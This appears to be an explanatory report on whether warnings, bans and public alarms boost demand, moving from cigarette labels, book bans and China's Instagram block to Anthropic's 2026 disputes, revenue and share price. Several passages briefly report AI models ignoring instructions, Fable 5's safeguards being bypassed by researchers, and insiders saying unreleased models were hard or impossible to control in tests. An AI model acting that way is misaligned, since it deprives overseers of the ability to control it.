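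Explaining why warnings gain trust also does not explain the other half of the reversal, the steep fall in orders without a warning. Cigarette orders fell from 3.00 packs to 0.87 when delivery was three months away, and sweetener orders fell from 5.50 packages to 0.80 after two weeks. People may lose interest in a product they cannot have yet or saw advertised two weeks earlier. A sweetener company would have done best in this experiment by omitting the warning and selling immediately.

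### How much weight the delayed effect can bear

The three experiments in the table averaged fewer than 20 people per group. With groups of 18, a difference has to be at least about two-thirds of a standard deviation to be statistically significant. The effects of warnings in other experiments, such as Bushman's with cream cheese and Ibrahim and colleagues' with chatbot banners, are usually much smaller. So when a small study finds a significant effect, its estimate is probably too large, even if the effect is real.

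The orders also varied widely. Smokers who saw the warning and expected a three-month wait ordered 5.16 packs on average, with a standard deviation of 7.38. Since nobody can order fewer than zero packs, a spread that wide means a few people ordered many. In a group of 18, one person who orders 20 packs instead of none raises the average by more than a pack. The smokers paid nothing until delivery, which may have made large orders easier.

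Several results only just reached the usual threshold for significance, a p-value below .05. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the warning had no effect. Of the six comparisons of warning with no warning in the table, one had a p-value of .06 and two had .05, including the rise in sweetener orders after two weeks. All three experiments had stronger evidence that the warning's effect changed over time, but that test combines the unsurprising early fall with the surprising later rise. A run of borderline results can arise by chance, or because researchers tried several analyses or left weaker studies unpublished, though nothing in the paper shows that this happened.

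Four experiments with different products and two kinds of delay had consistent results, which supports the theory. But the same team ran all four, and no independent replication appears to have been published since 2013. In a survey by the team, 23 marketing professors expected the opposite result, so the finding is surprising enough to need independent replication.

Evidence from outside the laboratory offers little support for a large delayed boost. Steinhart and colleagues themselves cite a 2006 meta-analysis in which warnings in cigarette advertising were not associated with lower cigarette consumption. This suggests the warnings failed to deter smokers, but it is not evidence of anything like the nearly sixfold increase in orders in the first experiment.

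Other research also supports the claim that admitting a drawback earns trust. Steinhart and colleagues draw on Martin Eisend's 2006 meta-analysis of two-sided advertising, among other work, to support the view that giving both sides makes people more confident in their knowledge of a product. They also cite it when they suggest that a voluntary warning may work differently from a compulsory one. In Noar and colleagues' meta-analysis of cigarette labels, picture warnings were 0.15 standard deviations more believable than text warnings. But a more believable message need not sell more. In the invented example, a 15-point increase in the buyer's confidence adds 15 to the product's value, so a drawback that adds more than 15 points of worry outweighs the gain.

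### A risk report beside a sales pitch

A developer that announces a model with both test scores and a list of dangers publishes a two-sided message, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April 2026. The developer chooses how much of the danger to describe, so buyers have more reason to see a risk report as candid than a compulsory cigarette warning. They may discount that candour if they distrust the developer's motives, much as the Israeli participants doubted that the warnings were voluntary.

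There is also often a delay between the warning and the purchase, because companies take months to approve a major purchase and a withheld model may go on sale later. Anthropic put the successor to Mythos Preview into a security product in August 2026, four months after the first announcement. By then, a customer might have remembered that the company was frank about its model but forgotten the problems it had listed.

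This is most likely for warnings about a model's behaviour. A tendency to ignore instructions is a drawback of using the model, as weight gain is a drawback of a hair-loss medicine. A manager who reads about it in April may worry enough to hold off, but by August feel less worried and still trust the developer's benchmark scores. The risk report would then have helped the sale.

Hacking skill differs from a medicine's side effect because it is what a security team is paying for. It is also the main point of the announcement, so construal-level theory gives no reason to expect it to fade from the buyer's mind. Most of the harm would fall on other people, so the buyer has less worry to forget. If the worry in the invented example starts at 2 instead of 25, the product is worth 53 to the buyer as soon as they read the warning. The delayed effect therefore matters least for the kind of warning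 that critics of AI companies usually have in mind.

Other differences, however, make a warning less likely to fade at a company than among smokers, at least if someone there checks the written record. The smokers in Israel ordered a $2 product on impulse and had only their memories to consult. A company can reread the risk report and ask its security staff about it before signing a contract.

Risk reports also can't be expected to do as much good as the best cigarette labels. A person who smokes a pack a day may see the pack 7,300 times a year, while a buyer may read a risk report once, or read only the summary. A banner that people see each time they open a chatbot, like those Ibrahim and colleagues tested, is closer to a pack label. Risk reports are mostly text and tables, so they are more like the text warnings that made no difference to cigar smokers than the pictures that did. But addiction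 stops many smokers from acting on a thought about quitting, as in CASA, while a company that becomes nervous about a model can usually decline to buy it.

*Scary Health Warnings Can Boost Sales*, by Carmon, Steinhart and Trope, offers advice to both sellers and regulators. Sellers who want a warning to deter fewer customers should leave a delay between the warning and the purchase instead of using small print, which loses the trust that an open warning earns. Regulators and others who want to warn people should repeat the message shortly before people decide. For AI, that would mean restating a model's known faults when a customer signs the contract or turns on a new feature, as well as in the launch-day report. The advice suits warnings about faults, because repeating a warning about a dangerous capability would also repeat the sales pitch.

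## The Streisand effect and attempts to restrict information or products

Governments, courts and school boards sometimes go beyond warning labels and try to remove a product or stop people from learning about something. When the attempt brings the thing more attention than it would otherwise have had, this is called the Streisand effect. In 2026 the US government twice restricted Anthropic's business, and sales and download figures from those months give some idea of whether the restrictions advertised its models.

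### The case that gave the effect its name

In 2002 Kenneth and Gabrielle Adelman began photographing the coast of California from a helicopter to document erosion. One of the roughly 12,000 pictures on their website showed the singer Barbra Streisand's house in Malibu. In 2003 Streisand sued Kenneth Adelman for $50 million for violating her privacy and demanded that he take the picture down. Before the lawsuit, people had downloaded it six times, including twice by her own lawyers. In the month after the press reported the case, more than 420,000 people visited the site. A judge dismissed the suit, and in 2005 Mike Masnick, founder of the blog Techdirt, named the Streisand effect after the case.

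One count is downloads of a single picture and the other is visitors to a whole website, but the gap between them is so large that this hardly matters. Almost nobody had looked at the picture, and nothing else happened that month to make the public curious about coastal erosion. Most attempts at suppression involve things that already have an audience, so measuring the effect of suppression requires a comparison group.

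### China blocks Instagram

On September 29, 2014, three days after protests began in Hong Kong, the Chinese government blocked the photo-sharing service Instagram. Political scientists collected location-tagged posts from mainland China and found that the average number of people in their sample who posted on Instagram each day fell 47%, from 6,368 to 3,376. The block attracted no new users, so Instagram itself did not benefit from a Streisand effect.

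Anyone who kept posting needed a VPN to get round the block. One app, VPN Express, went from 1,229th among iPhone downloads in China to sixth in a day. VPNs also gave users access to sites that China had blocked for years. New Twitter accounts opened from China jumped by more than 600% on the day of the block, and blocked political pages on Chinese-language Wikipedia received about 160,000 extra views.

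The researchers compared the mainland with Hong Kong, where people were closest to the protests but could still use Instagram. Twitter use did not jump there, so the block explains the rise on the mainland better than the protests do. Most of the new mainland users had no political motive, and nearly 80% of the accounts they first followed belonged to entertainers or athletes. But within days they were posting about Hong Kong's politics roughly as often as other users.

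The researchers call this a gateway effect. People get around a restriction to keep using something familiar, then discover other forbidden things. The researchers expect this when a block is sudden, the blocked service has no good substitute, and evasion carries little risk of punishment. China slowed Google for years before blocking it completely in 2014, which may have led users to give it up gradually rather than turn to VPNs.

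### Banned books in American libraries

Ananthakrishnan, Basavaraj and colleagues (2025), in *Book Bans in American Libraries*, studied library loans in 38 states between January 2021 and June 2022, when school districts and public libraries were removing many books, often about race, gender or sexuality. They compared the 25 most frequently banned titles with 349 other books that people had borrowed about as much before the bans.

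In the six months after a book's first ban, its library loans rose by about 12% relative to the comparison books. Loans in the two groups had followed similar trends in the months before. The result held when the comparison books were on the same subjects, so a general surge of interest in those subjects is an unlikely explanation. Because libraries own a limited number of copies, loans probably understate the rise in demand.

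Loans of the 443 other banned titles in the data did not detectably change. The researchers also could not see what happened in the individual libraries that removed a book. A ban in one school district may have led readers elsewhere to borrow a title that pupils in that district no longer could.

### Why an attempt to suppress something attracts people

News coverage is the simplest explanation, because people can't look for something they have never heard of. The book study supports this explanation. Among the 25 titles, loans rose by about 25% for those with the most exposure on Twitter and hardly changed for the rest. Loans also rose by about 25% for authors who had published little, but not for established writers, whose books readers presumably already knew. The Twitter result doesn't establish that exposure caused the rise, because a book that people are reading also gets more tweets.

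Psychological reactance predicts resentment among people who lose a freedom, which may explain some of the rise in loans but not all of it. Loans also rose by about 11% in states where no library had banned the book, close to the 12.5% in states with bans, and they rose about as much in Republican states as in Democratic ones. Readers in states without bans had lost no freedom, so reactance in the strict sense cannot explain their interest, though some may have been angry on behalf of others.

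People can also take an attempt at suppression as a sign that the thing is worth hiding. In 2013 France's domestic intelligence agency reportedly asked for part of a Wikipedia article about a military radio station to be removed, and the article became the most-viewed page on the French site. A buyer can weigh this sign as they would a developer's warning, so it is weaker evidence when it comes from an agency that objects to anything mildly embarrassing. The book study can't separate this effect from publicity, because news of a ban usually also told people what the book was about.

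### Why the famous cases mislead

Successful suppression rarely makes the news, so attempts at suppression can seem to backfire more often than they do. Suppose that of 1,000 attempts, 950 succeed and 50 backfire. If the press reports 40 of the backfires and only 10 of the successes, the public will conclude that suppression backfires 80% of the time, when the true rate is 5%.

The book bans show a similar pattern. The 25 titles with a measurable rise were about 5% of the 468 banned books in the data, and they received far more news coverage than the others. Four-fifths of the banned books were removed only in batches of eight or more, where no single title got much attention. A reader who follows the headlines would mostly hear about books that gained from being banned.

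Some of the strongest effects of book challenges are on books that libraries never buy. Even a study of every banned book would miss these effects, and the press has nothing to report when a librarian quietly decides against ordering a book. Education Week (2023) describes research by Kirsten Slungaard Mumma on 65 new books with LGBTQ characters that came out in the summer of 2022. Schools in districts that had faced a book challenge in the previous school year were 55% less likely to have acquired one of them. The challenges may not explain the whole gap, since these districts may have been less inclined to buy such books anyway.

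### Small obstacles usually work

Despite the Instagram episode, few Chinese internet users bothered to evade censorship in ordinary times. Twitter was already blocked in 2014, but a VPN cost little and the authorities did not punish people for using one. Even so, the researchers estimated that only about 0.026% of mainland internet users posted on Twitter on a given day, compared with 1.7% in Hong Kong, about 65 times the mainland rate. Mainland users had Weibo, a domestic equivalent, and most seem to have found it good enough.

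Roberts (2014), in *Fear, Friction, and Flooding*, argues from Chinese evidence that censorship works mainly by making information slightly harder to reach, and much less by frightening people. Someone who has to install a program to read a page will usually read something else, and won't try at all if they don't know the page exists. When China blocked all of Chinese-language Wikipedia in May 2015, mainland readers lost the articles they would have searched for and those they would have come across on its home page. They had found political and historical articles mostly by chance.

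Obstacles also reduce the use of products that people badly want. By one estimate, Americans under Prohibition drank 60% to 70% as much alcohol as before. A restriction can therefore lower consumption substantially even when determined people evade it and a black market thrives.

### Restricting a model is unlike restricting a photograph

A restriction on information tries to keep people from learning something, whereas a warning about a dangerous capability restricts nothing. Restrictions on information are fragile because information is easy to copy. Once the press had mentioned the picture of Streisand's house, 420,000 people could visit the site as easily as six.

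A restriction on a product is meant to stop people from using it, even if they know all about it. Publicity can make them want it more, but it does not give them access. If an AI model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can switch it off for everyone, and a VPN will not get around that. Any extra demand has to go to the developer's other models or to a rival's, or wait until the restricted model returns. Models whose files anyone can download are more like the Streisand photograph, since a later ban cannot recall the copies.

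Partial restrictions are the most likely to advertise a product, because they attract attention while leaving most people free to buy it. One school district's ban on a book drew the attention of readers in other states, who could still buy it. The Pentagon's action against Anthropic was also a partial restriction.

### The Pentagon calls Anthropic a supply-chain risk

The dispute was about how the US military could use Claude. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic to allow Claude's use for "all lawful purposes", which could include surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. On Friday, February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology within six months, and Hegseth announced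 that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally given to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

The designation cut Anthropic off from government work and ended partnerships with defence contractors, but the public and most companies could still buy Claude. A judge temporarily blocked it that spring. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld it, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

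Consumers responded at once, and US downloads of the Claude app roughly doubled in two days. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) cites estimates from the market research firm Sensor Tower that downloads rose 37% on the Friday and another 51% on the Saturday. Downloads of Google's Gemini, which had no part in the dispute, rose 9% over the same period. On the Saturday Claude became the most downloaded app in Apple's US store, and on March 2 it passed ChatGPT in daily US downloads for the first time. Anthropic told reporters that more than a million people were signing up each day that week, according to Fortune (2026).

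The comparison with Gemini shows that a general rush to AI apps cannot explain most of Claude's rise, but it does not show which part of the dispute caused it. Amodei's refusal, the government's punishment and OpenAI's deal all became public within about a day. Removals of the ChatGPT app jumped 295% on the Saturday, after OpenAI's announcement, which suggests that part of Claude's gain was a protest against OpenAI. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) also reports calls on social media to abandon ChatGPT, and describes the long-term effect on Anthropic's business as unclear.

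Politics and sympathy probably explain many of the downloads. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) attributed them to consumers siding with Anthropic, and DIGIT names the singer Katy Perry and the Democratic senator Brian Schatz among those who announced that they had switched. Claude was already rising before the dispute. It ranked 124th in Apple's US store on January 28 and 42nd just before Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements in February. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that it was in the top ten from then on, though Sensor Tower ranked it more than 20 places below the top on February 22. A new feature that let people import their chatbot's memory of them into Claude also made switching easier.

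The surge was also small compared with the audience of the market leader, ChatGPT, which had about 60 times as many mobile users as Claude. ChatGPT's daily US users had fallen only 2% in a week. 9to5Mac later described Claude's time at the top of the store as brief.

This episode is good evidence that a government's hostility can bring a company customers, but poor evidence that a product's perceived danger can, because the Pentagon objected to the limits Anthropic placed on its model, and buyers learned nothing new from the designation about what Claude could do. According to the Inquirer, the quarrel even made people more aware that chatbots might not be capable enough for war.

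### Business customers after the designation

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI published detailed financial figures at the time, so analysts relied on data from other firms, as Kitson (2026) explains in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*. Much of that data comes from Ramp, which provides company credit cards and bill payment to more than 70,000 American businesses and counts how many of them pay each AI company.

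Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* (2026) reports that 24.4% of its customers paid Anthropic in February and 30.6% in March, the largest monthly gain Ramp had recorded. But the previous record was February's gain, and the designation came only on the second-to-last day of that month, so Anthropic was already gaining business customers at a record pace before the government acted. The share of businesses paying for any AI was also rising, and it passed half in March.

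Ramp concluded that businesses had "shrugged it off", which describes a threat that failed rather than one that backfired. Ramp's customers are mostly smaller firms, few of which are likely to depend on Pentagon contracts. If a large defence supplier dropped Claude, the data might barely show it.

### The June withdrawal

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for selected partners working on cyber defence. Three days later, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. The company could not check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed on sale.

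The US government issued its order after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Chow (2026) covered it the next day in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*. The order amounted to an unusually forceful official warning, but Anthropic played down the danger. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the weaknesses the model had found as minor and already known, and said other public models could find them too.

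According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce.

If the withdrawal advertised Anthropic's models, the company's share of business customers should have grown faster afterwards. The table combines Ramp's figures for several months. The May figures come from Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026). The July figures, and the monthly changes used to calculate the June figures, come from 方's *Anthropic 領跑美國企業 AI 應用市場 佔比逾四成* (2026).

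| Month in 2026 | Businesses paying Anthropic | Businesses paying OpenAI | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 24.4% | about 35% | Designation announced on February 27 |
| March | 30.6% | 35.2% | Claude tops the US app store |
| May | 41% | 39% | Last full month before the withdrawal |
| June | 42.4% | 39.5% | Models withdrawn on June 12 |
| July | 43.5% | 39.7% | Fable 5 returns on July 1 |

Anthropic's share rose by about five points a month between March and May, a period that includes the Mythos announcement in April. It then rose by one to two points in June and 1.1 points in July. Elon Musk's company xAI, which had lost no models, gained 0.9 points in July from a much smaller base. These figures show no sign of a Streisand effect on the scale of the consumer rush in March.

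The slowdown doesn't prove that the withdrawal drove customers away either. Growth has to slow eventually as more businesses become customers. OpenAI's share also barely moved, so Anthropic's customers did not leave for it in large numbers. Ramp counts a business as a customer if it pays for any Anthropic product, so the share would not change if an existing customer became eager to try Fable 5.

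Spending on Fable 5 itself would be a better measure, but the model had been on sale for only three days before the order, too short a time to establish a baseline. After its return, it trailed its main rival, OpenAI's cheaper GPT-5.6 Sol. IT之家's *7月美国AI消费* (2026) puts July spending on Fable 5 at about 75% of spending on Sol. 方's figures, 11.4% of all spending against 23%, imply only about half, although both accounts use Ramp data.

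Several things besides the withdrawal affected those sales. Anthropic changed Fable 5's price repeatedly in July. At first, some subscriptions included the model for up to half of the weekly usage limit, but from July 8 those subscribers had to buy credits to use it. To satisfy the government, Anthropic had also added a stricter filter, which blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Buyers drawn in by the publicity would have found a more expensive and more restrictive product than the one the government had withdrawn.

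The circumstances also made a gateway effect unlikely. The order was sudden, but customers had close substitutes in Anthropic's older models and rivals' products, and nobody could bypass a shutdown on Anthropic's own servers. A Streisand effect could still have occurred among people outside Ramp's data, such as individual subscribers or foreign companies, whose governments had just seen the US government cut off a leading model overnight. Daily download figures like those for March don't appear to be public for the weeks around the withdrawal.

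## Customers and investors after public alarms about AI models

Ramp counts how many American businesses pay Anthropic, but its figures leave out foreign customers and investors. Better evidence became available on October 26, 2026, when Anthropic published its S-1, the prospectus a company must file in the United States before it sells shares to the public. The shares began trading on November 19, so when another alarm came five days later, the share price showed investors' reactions minute by minute.

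### The warnings of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, but no leading laboratory paused. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

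Investors didn't pull back either. According to Stanford University's AI Index, private investment in generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, reached about $25 billion in 2023, nearly nine times the 2022 figure, and grew by a further 19% in 2024. But the boom was under way before either warning. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, four months before the letter, and Microsoft had announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023. The warnings failed to stop investment, but that does not mean they increased it.

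### What Anthropic announced in April 2026

Fortune (2026) first reported on Claude Mythos in March, after draft blog posts that mentioned the model turned up in a publicly accessible data store. Anyone following Anthropic closely knew that a stronger model was coming before the company announced it on April 7.

Anthropic supported its warning with examples that outsiders could check. Besides the old flaw in OpenBSD, Mythos Preview had found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the problem. The model had also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most of the world's servers, so that someone with an ordinary account could take complete control of a machine. The maintainers of all three programs had already fixed the flaws.

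For many unrepaired flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash of the description, a short code that does not reveal the text it was computed from. Once the company publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the description existed in April. A developer with no real findings could also publish hashes, but people would find out later, when it had nothing to reveal.

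The limited access programme, Project Glasswing, began with eleven outside partners, including Apple, Cisco and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model for defensive work, such as scanning their own code or staging attacks on their own systems. Anthropic promised to report within 90 days on what it had learned, and gave $4 million to groups that look after open-source software.

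Part of Anthropic's announcement warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe if hacking skills like the model's spread to careless or hostile groups. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, hosted the model for approved customers and published a product notice the same day. The notice, *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), presents the same skills as a way for security teams to work faster and describes the model as part of "a fundamentally new model class".

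Outside experts confirmed much of the warning. Britain's AI Security Institute and Epoch AI both found that Mythos Preview was unusually good at hacking, although the lead maintainer of curl got little out of it. On the day of the announcement, Simon Willison, an independent software developer who writes widely read commentary on language models, published *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), which also passed on Anthropic's argument that the software industry needed time to prepare.

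Three days after the announcement, Fortune wrote that holding back a model was an unusual choice for a company preparing to sell shares, but could pay off in the long run. The magazine noted that OpenAI had made a similar decision about GPT-2 in 2019.

### How the withheld model became a product

On June 9, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic put Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) describes the safeguards that the company judged made the model safe enough to sell. Filters blocked answers in risky areas such as hacking and biology, and in most of these cases the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic said at least 95% of sessions never needed the weaker model.

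This reversed part of the April decision, but Anthropic had prepared for it. Its April page ruled out general release only for Mythos Preview and named the safe sale of similar models as an eventual goal. Dianne Na Penn, who leads product management for the company's research, told Nolan that the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails". The release came about a week after Anthropic confidentially filed its first paperwork for a stock-market listing. A company about to show its accounts to investors has a reason to start selling its best model, so the timing could reflect either greater confidence in the guardrails or the planned listing.

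Fable 5's filters were meant to block hacking, so anyone who wanted the model because of the warning about hacking would have been disappointed. Customers could still buy the general ability behind the hacking skill. A million tokens cost them $10 to feed in and $50 to generate, which was double what Opus 4.8 cost but 60% less than Glasswing members were to pay for Mythos Preview. The premium over Opus 4.8 does not measure the alarm's value, because Anthropic also presented Fable 5 as better at coding, office work and handling images than anything it had sold before.

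Three days after the release, the US government's order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 until July 1. On October 6, six months after the alarm, the company replaced the Glasswing membership list with three tiers of access that security teams can apply for and that include its strongest models, making the skill described in the alarm a regular product.

### Revenue before and after the announcement

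Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to the S-1 figures reported in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026). That total combines the months before and after the Mythos announcement, but the third-quarter results make it possible to estimate each quarter separately. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second quarter. Second-quarter revenue must therefore have been about $11.6 billion, which leaves about $4.7 billion for the first.

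| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compared with the quarter before | Main events |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | about $4.7 billion | | Pentagon designation; leak about Mythos |
| April to June | about $11.6 billion | about 2.5 times | Mythos announcement; release and withdrawal of Fable 5 |
| July to September | $16.8 billion | 1.45 times | Fable 5 back on sale |

Anthropic's revenue grew two and a half times in the quarter when it warned the public about Mythos, but it was already growing very fast, so the increase is not strong evidence that alarms sell. According to the investment firm InterCapital, Anthropic's run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion early in the second quarter, about when the company announced Mythos, and to $47 billion by late May.

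Whether a run rate of $47 billion is more than Anthropic would have reached without the alarm depends on how one extends the earlier trend, and the data don't show which method is right. Between the end of December and early April, the run rate grew by about 45% a month, or about $6.6 billion a month. If it had kept growing by 45% a month, it would have reached about $57 billion by late May, which would mean that growth slowed after the alarm. If it had instead kept rising by $6.6 billion a month, it would have reached only about $41 billion, which would mean that growth sped up.

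In Ramp's figures, Anthropic's share of business customers grew slightly more slowly in April and May than in March, before the announcement, which suggests little change. Few of Ramp's customers could have joined Glasswing, so any effect on them would have had to come through the models Anthropic already sold.

The same is true of most of Anthropic's revenue. If Mythos Preview had accounted for just a tenth of the $17 billion rise in the run rate between early April and late May, the 50 or so organisations with access would have been paying more than $30 million a year each on average, even though free credits were meant to cover much of their use. If the alarm increased sales substantially that spring, it did so by making people think better of Claude in general. That is possible, since buyers who learn that a company's newest model is remarkable might reasonably assume that its older ones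 are good too.

Buyers also had a more direct reason to choose Anthropic, which was the performance of a model available to anyone. PitchBook (2026), a financial research firm, reported that in early June this model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 69.2% on a demanding test of software engineering, against 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. PitchBook also counted more than 1,000 customers with contracts worth over $1 million a year, and estimated that existing customers increased their spending by at least 40% a year. A company that spends that much will normally test the tools on its own work, and may not care much what their maker has said publicly about a different model.

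Sales in the third quarter support this view. Anthropic had by then had months of publicity about the danger of its models, including a government order to restrict them, yet its growth slowed from about 150% to 45%. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to the quality of Anthropic's models relative to its rivals'. Users disliked several of the Opus models, some objected to how long Anthropic kept data from Fable 5, and OpenAI's competing Astra model impressed people. A summer dip in demand may also have contributed. Anthropic's reputation for dangerous capabilities evidently didn't protect it from a rival with a better product, although 45% growth in three months is still enormous compared with other industries.

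### What happened to the valuation

Anthropic's valuation rose even more noticeably than its revenue. At the time of the announcement, Fortune put it at around $380 billion. By June 1, a $65 billion funding round had valued the company at $965 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*. In November, Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each, which valued it at $1.5 trillion.

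A private company's valuation changes only when it sells new shares, so the $380 billion figure was already out of date in April. Revenue had grown enormously in the meantime, which would have raised the price even without an alarm. At the end of 2025, $380 billion would have been about 42 times Anthropic's run rate, but by early April it was only about 13 times. The $965 billion price was about 21 times the run rate in late May. That is between the two earlier ratios, so there is no obvious sign that investors paid extra for danger.

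Fortune (2026) wrote in June that Anthropic's advances in coding and cybersecurity "have rattled markets and also enticed new business customters". Both effects are plausible, but Fortune attributes them to the advances rather than the warnings. A model that can break into most software would have frightened investors in other companies and attracted customers even if Anthropic had announced it as a triumph.

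The rise in the valuation also caused most of the $80.7 billion net loss that Anthropic reported for the first half of 2026. Rijo explains that $72.4 billion of the loss was a non-cash charge. The company had raised money through notes that investors could exchange for shares. As the shares became more valuable, so did the notes, and Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss. Mowshowitz calculates that the business brought in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent.

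Mowshowitz reads Anthropic’s S-1, the prospectus for its share sale, as playing down the danger of AI "quite a lot". In his reading, it mentions the possibility of a catastrophe for humanity only briefly and treats controlling AI mostly as a routine engineering problem. The filing does include 94 pages of risks, according to Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”*, but companies list risks in a prospectus because the law requires it and because investors may sue over anything left out. If alarms raised valuations, a company selling shares might be expected to feature them prominently, so the restrained language suggests that Anthropic and its bankers did not expect fear to sell shares. This is only a hint, because lawyers dislike dramatic claims of any kind in a prospectus.

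### What experiments add

Revenue and valuation figures can't separate a warning's effect from that of the model it describes, but an experiment could. The closest experiment to date is Ibrahim and colleagues' chatbot test. Its warnings slightly reduced people's willingness to return to the chatbot, but they described a fault rather than a capability.

If capability warnings had equally small effects, a test comparing two groups would need about 700 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 standard deviations. Recruiting that many members of the public is easy, and the chatbot experiment had about 650 people in each of its four groups. Recruiting people who approve million-dollar software contracts is much harder, because there are few of them and they don't fill in online surveys for small payments. Small studies of these managers could only detect large effects,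 and could easily miss the effect of a warning that moved the whole market by a few per cent.

### How an event study works

Share prices offer another way to measure what people do with their money. Investors trade within minutes of hearing news, so a researcher can look at a company's shares on the day of an alarm and ask how far they moved beyond what the rest of the market would predict. Economists call this an event study, and its central quantity is the abnormal return:

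abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

The return is the percentage change in the share price over the day. The researcher estimates α and β from daily prices before the event, usually over several months. β measures how strongly the shares tend to move with the market, and α is their average daily return when the market is flat. The expression in brackets is the return expected from the market's movement.

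A hypothetical software company's shares usually move 1.5% for every 1% move in the market, with an α of zero. On the day an AI developer announces a model that can do much of what the company's product does, the market falls 2% and the company's shares fall 7%. Given the market's fall, the expected loss is 3%, so the abnormal return is −4%. A newspaper that attributed the whole 7% fall to fears about AI would overstate the announcement's effect by three-quarters.

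Even the −4% might be due to chance. If this company's abnormal returns normally have a standard deviation of 2.5%, a move of 4% or more in either direction happens on about one ordinary day in nine. Averaging over ten similar companies would reduce the noise, but by less than if their returns were independent, because software news tends to move their shares together.

An event study also requires that the news be new and that nothing else important happen at the same time. The Mythos announcement fits the first requirement poorly, because Fortune had revealed the model in March and investors could have reacted then. Anthropic was also still a private company, so it had no share price to study. A researcher could study only other companies' share prices, and their movements would be ambiguous. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, for example, sell security software and were partners in Glasswing.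 Investors might sell their shares because a model that finds flaws cheaply could replace their products, or buy them because frightened companies spend more on defence.

A fall in security companies' shares after an alarm could even be a sign that the warning worked as an advertisement. Investors who sell a security firm's shares because of Mythos believe that Mythos is good at security work. The drop in the firm's value would roughly measure the sales these investors expect Mythos's developer to take from it.

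### The Axios report of November 24

Anthropic's shares were already trading when the next big alarm came. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) appeared on the news site Axios at 5:45 a.m. in New York, which gave investors almost four hours to read it before the market opened. Citing more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at the two companies, Mills reported that many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be safely released. According to these sources, researchers had found the models hard or even impossible to control in internal tests, and some insiders thought the companies should stop training new ones.

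The report also contained good news for investors. The unreleased models were far more powerful than anything on sale, and one of Anthropic's had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for more than 150 years. Customers lose nothing if they cannot buy the model, but investors have to consider whether the company will ever be paid for it.

Suppose, using invented figures, that investors think a company's next model will be worth $100 billion if released and see a 90% chance of release, so they value it at $90 billion. A public warning then convinces them that the model is much more powerful than they had thought, and also much harder to control. They now think it would be worth $130 billion if released, but see only a 60% chance of release, so they value it at $78 billion and the share price falls. If they had cut the chance only to 75%, the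 model's value would have risen to $97.5 billion. With these figures, the warning raises the share price as long as investors still see more than about a 69% chance of release.

24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI and Anthropic staff fear top AI models are too dangerous* (2026) warns that models a company holds back earn no revenue, while the valuations of chip makers, data centres and cloud companies depend on stronger models continuing to arrive on schedule. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has committed roughly $800 billion to computing, which it must pay whether or not it releases a model. A withheld model can still be worth something, because its developer can use it in its own research. Mills also describes a proposal under which companies would keep their strongest models in-house and sell products based on them, for instance in science or mathematics.

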